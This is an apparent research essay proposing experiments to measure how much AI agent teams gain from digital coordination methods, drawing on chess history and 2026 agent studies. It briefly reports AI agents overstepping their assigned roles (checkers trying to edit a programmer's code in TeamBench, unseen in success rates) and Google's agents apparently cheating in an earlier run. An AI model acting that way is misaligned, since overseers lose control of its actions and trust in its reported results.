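AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump worth ten or more years of progress between 1984 and 2018. The largest was worth about four years and came in 2008, although AI Impacts' general review puts it in 2007 and at just over five years. Around the time of the jump, the Swedish Chess Computer Association began testing some programs on a faster computer, and a new version of Rybka took the lead. Other rating lists also recorded a large jump for Rybka at about that time without changing their hardware. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points, roughly the amount by which the Swedish jump exceeded the others. The faster computer therefore probably accounts for about 120 points of the jump and better software for the rest.

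In computer chess, one software method could match the benefit of far more computing power. A program that stops its search in the middle of an exchange of pieces may count a queen as won when it is about to lose its own. Programmers solved this with quiescence search, which follows captures until they run out. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search played as well as one that looked four moves further ahead without it. Looking that much further can take up to a thousand times as many positions, while quiescence search takes only two to four times as many. The method was therefore equivalent to up to 250 to 500 times as much computing power. Programmers were using it by the late 1970s, about twenty years before Deep Blue won.

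Even a gain of that size didn't produce a ten-year jump at human level, which fits the early-gains argument. But chess is one narrow skill with fixed rules and a clear result, so programmers could test each new method right away. A general worker has to combine many skills, and a gap in any of them could delay the benefit of the rest.

Chess also doesn't require the kind of teamwork an office needs. Deep Blue's chips searched the positions they received and returned a score. That didn't involve the parts of group work that AI agents still do badly, which are explaining a plan, noticing another agent's mistake and working out what a customer wants.

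Finally, a chess program that passes human level doesn't help anyone build a better one, except as a practice opponent. Chess programs gained rating points at a fairly steady pace because people, and later self-play, kept improving them. AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own improvement, so they could pass through the human range in much less time than the two decades chess programs took.

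## What evidence would settle the question?

Decades of ratings show how chess programs improved from below human level to above it. Nobody has kept a similar record of how much AI systems gain from better working methods. Researchers could start one now by giving several generations of models the same projects and varying only the methods each generation uses.

### Four generations, three ways of working

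The main experiment would take, say, four generations of models below human level and have each do the same projects in three ways:

1. One agent does the whole project.
2. A team works as people do. Each member has a private workspace, learns the project by reading about it, and tells the others things in messages and meetings.
3. A team uses every digital advantage its engineers can get to work. It can copy an agent that has already studied the project, load one agent's cache into another, exchange internal states, and start or shut down copies as the work requires.

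Researchers would calculate the method multiplier for each generation by comparing the human-like team with either the lone agent or the digital team, whichever does better. Kim and colleagues' comparison of nine models and Khatua and colleagues' paired programming tasks are partial versions of this experiment, but neither included a team with the digital advantages.

The human-like team should have everything a good human team has, including a shared repository, a task list, a manager and automatic tests. Otherwise, part of the digital team's measured gain would come from ordinary tools. The limits on communication should also scale with the agents' speed. A human speaker can say 9,000 words an hour, so agents that work ten times as fast as people should be allowed 90,000. If they were limited to 9,000, they would spend most of their time waiting for one another, and part of the measured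 gain would come from speed.

Telling agents to respect these limits isn't enough. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divided work among a planner, a programmer and a checker. Checkers tried to edit the programmer's code 256 times when only instructions separated the roles, and 72 times when the operating system also restricted what each agent could open. The teams' success rates in the two conditions were statistically indistinguishable, so the results alone would not have revealed the rule-breaking.

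Researchers could also remove the human losses one at a time. *Worse Together* (2026) comes close to doing this for conflicting aims. In its 77 scenarios, users with different goals share a clinic's calendar, a computing budget or a group booking. Either one agent acts for all the users, or each user has a separate agent. In the personal-assistant scenarios, the single agent fulfilled a targeted user's request about twice as often as the teams did, even when the teams could exchange messages. But a single agent also has nobody to coordinate with, so isolating the effect of conflicting aims would require another team in which every agent serves all the users.

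### Time or cost to reach a fixed result

Success rates stop showing gains once models solve every task. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on the unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6, partly because newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now solve the games easily. If a lone agent and a team both solve every game, their success rates are equal even if one took a tenth of the time.

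Another of their tasks comes closer to what the experiment needs. GPT-5.6 Sol agents had 96 hours to build the smallest possible program that could recognise handwritten digits with 99.4 per cent accuracy. The best human-made program known to the researchers was 2,461 bytes. Four agents that shared notes and results beat it after about 20 hours and eventually reached 1,957 bytes. The best of four agents working separately reached only 3,160 bytes in the full 96 hours. The collaborating agents therefore got to 2,461 bytes at least 4.8 times as fast as the separate agents, which might never have got there.

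An easier target would have given the opposite result. The separate agents got below 15,000 bytes while the team was still at about 75,000, and the team took about an hour to catch up. Researchers therefore need to choose several targets in advance and report the multiplier for each. The 4.8 isn't a method multiplier, though, because it compares the team with agents that couldn't communicate, and people can share notes too.

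A fixed set of projects also becomes easier with each generation of models. Khatua and colleagues found that splitting the work did the most harm on tasks of medium difficulty. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that teams of a stronger model added little on tasks that were easy for that model but clearly helped on tasks that were still hard for it. The measured gain could therefore rise and fall over four generations only because the projects went from too hard to too easy. To check for this, researchers should also test each generation on projects that take one of its agents, working alone, about eight hours.

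### Equal computation and equal time

A method can save time and still waste computation. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, timed one to five agents on sets of twenty small programming jobs. When most jobs depended on earlier ones and the researchers assigned them in advance, teams finished 1.13 times as fast as one agent on average but used 5.83 times as many tokens, so they did about a sixth as much work per token. Someone with a tight deadline and plenty of chips might accept that.

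The method multiplier therefore holds computation equal, but the experiment should also compare results after equal time, because a lone agent may be very efficient and still finish too late. Teams don't always save time, though. Across all the jobs, the median speed-up over one agent was 1.36 for teams with assigned work and 0.88 for teams that chose their own, so the latter were typically slower.

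The result can also depend on how much computation the agents get. In one of Park and colleagues' games, five communicating agents won 65 per cent of the time when each had a full allowance of moves, far more often than a single agent with all five allowances. When the five had to share one allowance, they never got past the first level and did worse than a single agent. In *WybeCoder* (2026), a system for writing programs with proofs that they are correct, extra computation kept improving a team's run for up to 1,200 calls to the model, after which starting a second run was better. For an agent working in sequence, starting a second run was better after only 22 calls. A test that allows little computation could therefore miss most of what a team can gain.

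A team should also beat the same number of agents working separately, with only the best result kept. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts should score about

μ + σa

where a is about 1.5 for ten attempts and 2.5 for a hundred. On a task of classifying points in a network, Wang and colleagues' lone agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of a hundred should score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten such teams should score about 92. That is a gain of 13 per cent from the same hundred agents, and the measured gain was 17 per cent. Ten teams of ten also beat one team of a hundred on all four tasks where the researchers tried both, by 8 to 30 per cent. An experiment that put all its agents into one big team would understate what digital methods can do.

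The best arrangement may also change from model to model. Wang and colleagues' teams did worse with a manager on all three reported tasks, whereas a lead agent helped the pairs of GPT-5.5 agents in the paired programming tests. Each generation of model should therefore get the same amount of tuning. If engineers spend months organising a team of the newest model and an afternoon on the oldest, gains from method will seem to grow with ability.

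### Why people should do the same projects

Agents limited to human methods may work together worse than people do. Suppose four people finish a project 2.5 times as fast as one person, but four agents using human methods finish it only 1.5 times as fast as one agent. With every digital advantage, the four agents finish it 3 times as fast as one agent. The digital advantages then give a multiplier of 2, but the agents' speedup from working together is only 1.2 times that of the people. Most of the gain goes to bringing the agents level with people at working together.

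Kim and colleagues' *TeamBench* shows that such a comparison is possible. In 40 sessions, people worked under the same enforced roles as the agents. Human teams put more effort into passing on missing information, while people paired with agents often just approved the agents' work. Longer projects would cost far more to repeat with people. The human teams should have worked together before, because strangers would lose more time than an ordinary team and make the agents look better than they are.

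### A worked example

These multipliers are invented. They show two possible results of the experiment, with all four generations below human level.

| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains come early | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Gains come late | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

If the final multiplier is 5, the early share is ln 4.4 / ln 5, or 0.92, in the first row and ln 1.5 / ln 5, or 0.25, in the second. The first row strongly supports the claim and the second counts against it. If the final multiplier is 100, the shares fall to 0.32 and 0.09, so the claim is false in both cases, even though the experimental results are the same.

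The levelling off in the first row suggests but doesn't prove that little remains to be gained. A fifth generation might be the first that can pool what its copies learn on the job, and the multiplier could then start rising again.

The second row is easier to interpret. With an early multiplier of 1.5, the claim holds only if the final one stays below 2.25. The multiplier grew by about 15 per cent between the last two generations, and three more such increases would take it past 2.25. With an early multiplier of 4.4, the claim holds as long as the final one stays below about 19. The experiment could therefore come close to refuting the claim before AI reaches human level, but confirming the claim would also require a limit on the final multiplier.

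### Putting a limit on the final multiplier

Researchers could measure how much computation human-like teams waste to estimate the largest possible gain from removing that waste. A team that uses 60 per cent of its tokens on communicating, relearning what a colleague already knows and repeating work could gain at most a factor of 2.5. A 20-fold gain would be possible only if the team wasted at least 95 per cent of its tokens.

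This limit holds only if the rest of the work is necessary, but better sharing can reduce that work too. In one of Park and colleagues' tests, three agents wrote a program to pack irregular pieces into a rectangle. The first proposed placing each piece where it touched the most others, but its version was slow. The second rebuilt the idea from the first agent's message and made it fast, and the third improved the rule. You couldn't tell from a log of any one agent working alone that it could have skipped most of its search.

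When teams are compared over equal time, Amdahl's law limits how much faster a team can be than a single agent. If 90 per cent of a project can run in parallel, five agents can finish it at most 3.6 times as fast as one. If a human-like team of five is already 1.8 times as fast as one agent, better coordination can at most double its speed. On Mieczkowski and colleagues' most divisible jobs, teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents with assigned work did not fall significantly short of the limit, so they had little left to gain from better coordination. The other two models' teams did fall significantly short.

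Researchers can't assume that limits found with small teams hold for large ones, because raising λ, the exponent that links research output to the number of workers, helps large teams much more. They could measure the multiplier with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents to see how quickly it grows. None of these methods would detect an advantage that nobody has thought of yet.

### Evidence from companies

Companies that use agents could estimate λ for each generation of models from their own records. If doubling the number of agents on a project raised output by 41 per cent with one generation and 62 per cent with the next, λ would have risen from 0.5 to 0.7. The estimates from GitHub suggest that doubling the number of people raises output by 40 to 56 per cent, so the newer agents would be working together better than people do.

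Companies could also record how much adopting agents reduces human coordination. They should count coordination hours per finished project, because the share of the week people spend in meetings can be misleading. Suppose a project used to take 1,000 hours of human work, 300 of them in meetings, reviews and handovers, and now takes 200, with 80 of them spent on coordination. Coordination hours have fallen by almost three-quarters, even though their share of the work has risen from 30 to 40 per cent.

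Ordinary records can't show what caused such changes, because groups whose work divides easily will probably adopt agents first. A laboratory could test the cause by randomly choosing half its research groups and switching off their agents' shared notes for a month, with the model and computing budget unchanged. Any difference in output would come from the method. The laboratory could test other advantages the same way, such as copying an agent that has already read the project's code.

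### Experiments on the returns to AI research

The debate over a software intelligence explosion has a similar gap in its evidence. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two economic models to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. One model implies that more research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, and the other implies that it can't. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's view that there is no good estimate of how strongly research depends on having both labour and computing power.

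Researchers have proposed giving groups randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how many useful ideas they find. A large cut in computing power would be especially informative because it imitates a large increase in labour. If ten times the labour and ten times the computing power produce ten times the progress, a group with its normal staff and a tenth of its computing power is a small version of a laboratory with its normal computing power and ten times the staff.

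Under Greenblatt's formula, in which progress is proportional to computing power raised to the 0.45, the group would still make 35 per cent of its normal progress. Ten times the labour would then make a whole laboratory about 3.5 times as fast. If the group made only 10 per cent of its normal progress, the extra labour would add nothing, however high the AI researchers' method multiplier was. The two cases would be much harder to distinguish after a small cut in computing power.

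Another proposal is to test how often improvements found in small training runs also work in large ones. A third is to measure how much software progress comes from better training data instead of better algorithms, since a large role for data might make a software intelligence explosion less likely. Tests at the largest scale require as many chips as a leading company's training run, so very few organisations could do them.

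### What a single impressive run can show

In May 2026 Google announced that a few dozen agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google didn't say how many attempts the agents had needed or define what it counted as human help. In an earlier run the agents had apparently cheated, so the engineers added safeguards and started again. Simple operating systems are common student projects with public code, but Google reported no check for copying. It also didn't release the prompt, the code or the logs.

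Rabanser and colleagues still count the run as evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. But the run gives no information about the multiplier, because Google didn't report what one agent, or a team working as people do, could have built with the same 2.6 billion tokens.

Luck also has a large effect on the best result. In Park and colleagues' packing task, the best of 20 three-agent teams scored 0.945 in three hours. The better of two four-agent teams, using the same model and up to 72 hours, scored only 0.910, which the researchers attribute to the small number of runs. Anyone who saw only those two scores might conclude that the extra time and agent did harm.

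### What else could mislead the tests

Better models usually come with better tools. If the newest generation also has a better way to search code or store notes, its gain reflects both the model and the tools. To separate these effects, researchers could run old models with new tools and new models with old ones. Some old models won't be able to use the new tools at all, which would be evidence that the advantage requires a certain level of model ability.

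The choice of tasks can also favour agents. In Park and colleagues' study, agent teams did best when a program could score each attempt, because agents could then tell which of their teammates' ideas to adopt. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the feedback is less reliable, two agents that communicated did no better than two separate attempts. Much office work has no automatic score, so researchers should draw projects at random from companies' real backlogs and have experts judge the results without knowing who produced them.

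Training for teamwork is harder to deal with because it blurs the line between ability and method. If a company trains a model to answer colleagues' questions promptly, its teams will improve even if their organisation stays the same. To partly address this, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested 19 models on teamwork but scored each only on tasks it could solve alone when given all the facts. Teamwork scores differed by up to 11 points out of 100 between models with nearly the same general capability, so teamwork is partly a separate skill, though general capability still predicted much of the score.

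The crossed experiment could use two versions of one model, only one of them trained in teamwork. If both do equally well alone, any difference in how well their teams perform is a gain from method under the definitions used here. Wu and colleagues' own scores are less suitable for this, because some of their tests involve calming an upset colleague or resisting a teammate who threatens to leave, which copies of one model may rarely need to do.

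### Which results should change people's minds?

The thresholds in this table are judgement calls. Both sides should agree on them, or on better ones, before seeing the results.

| Measurement | Supports early gains | Counts against early gains |
|---|---|---|
| Method multiplier below human level | Passes 3 while models still fail at much of what people can do, then levels off | Stays below 1.5, or grows faster with each generation |
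| The same digital advantages given to weak and strong models | Weak models gain at least as much | Weak models gain little and strong ones a lot |
| Loss when agents split work using human methods | About the same as for human teams | Much larger, so digital methods mostly repair it |
| Extra output from doubling the number of agents | More than 56 per cent | Less than 40 per cent |
| Human coordination hours per project | Fall by more than half while people still do the hardest parts | Hardly fall until agents can do the whole project |

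A multiplier of 3 would be enough to support the claim only if the final multiplier stayed below 9, so the limits on future gains matter as much as the first row. If weak models reach a high multiplier and those limits turn out to be low, people who expect late gains should change their minds. People who expect early gains should do so if carefully organised teams of several generations gain almost nothing with equal computation.

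A striking speedup in projects shouldn't change either side's view, because it could come from running more agents, using faster ones or giving AI the last step that people used to do, without any improvement in method.

Researchers need to take the early measurements before the final multiplier is known, because companies withdraw old models. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026, and Kim and colleagues could not include it in their software and terminal tests. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem, since anyone who keeps a copy can rerun the same experiment in ten years.
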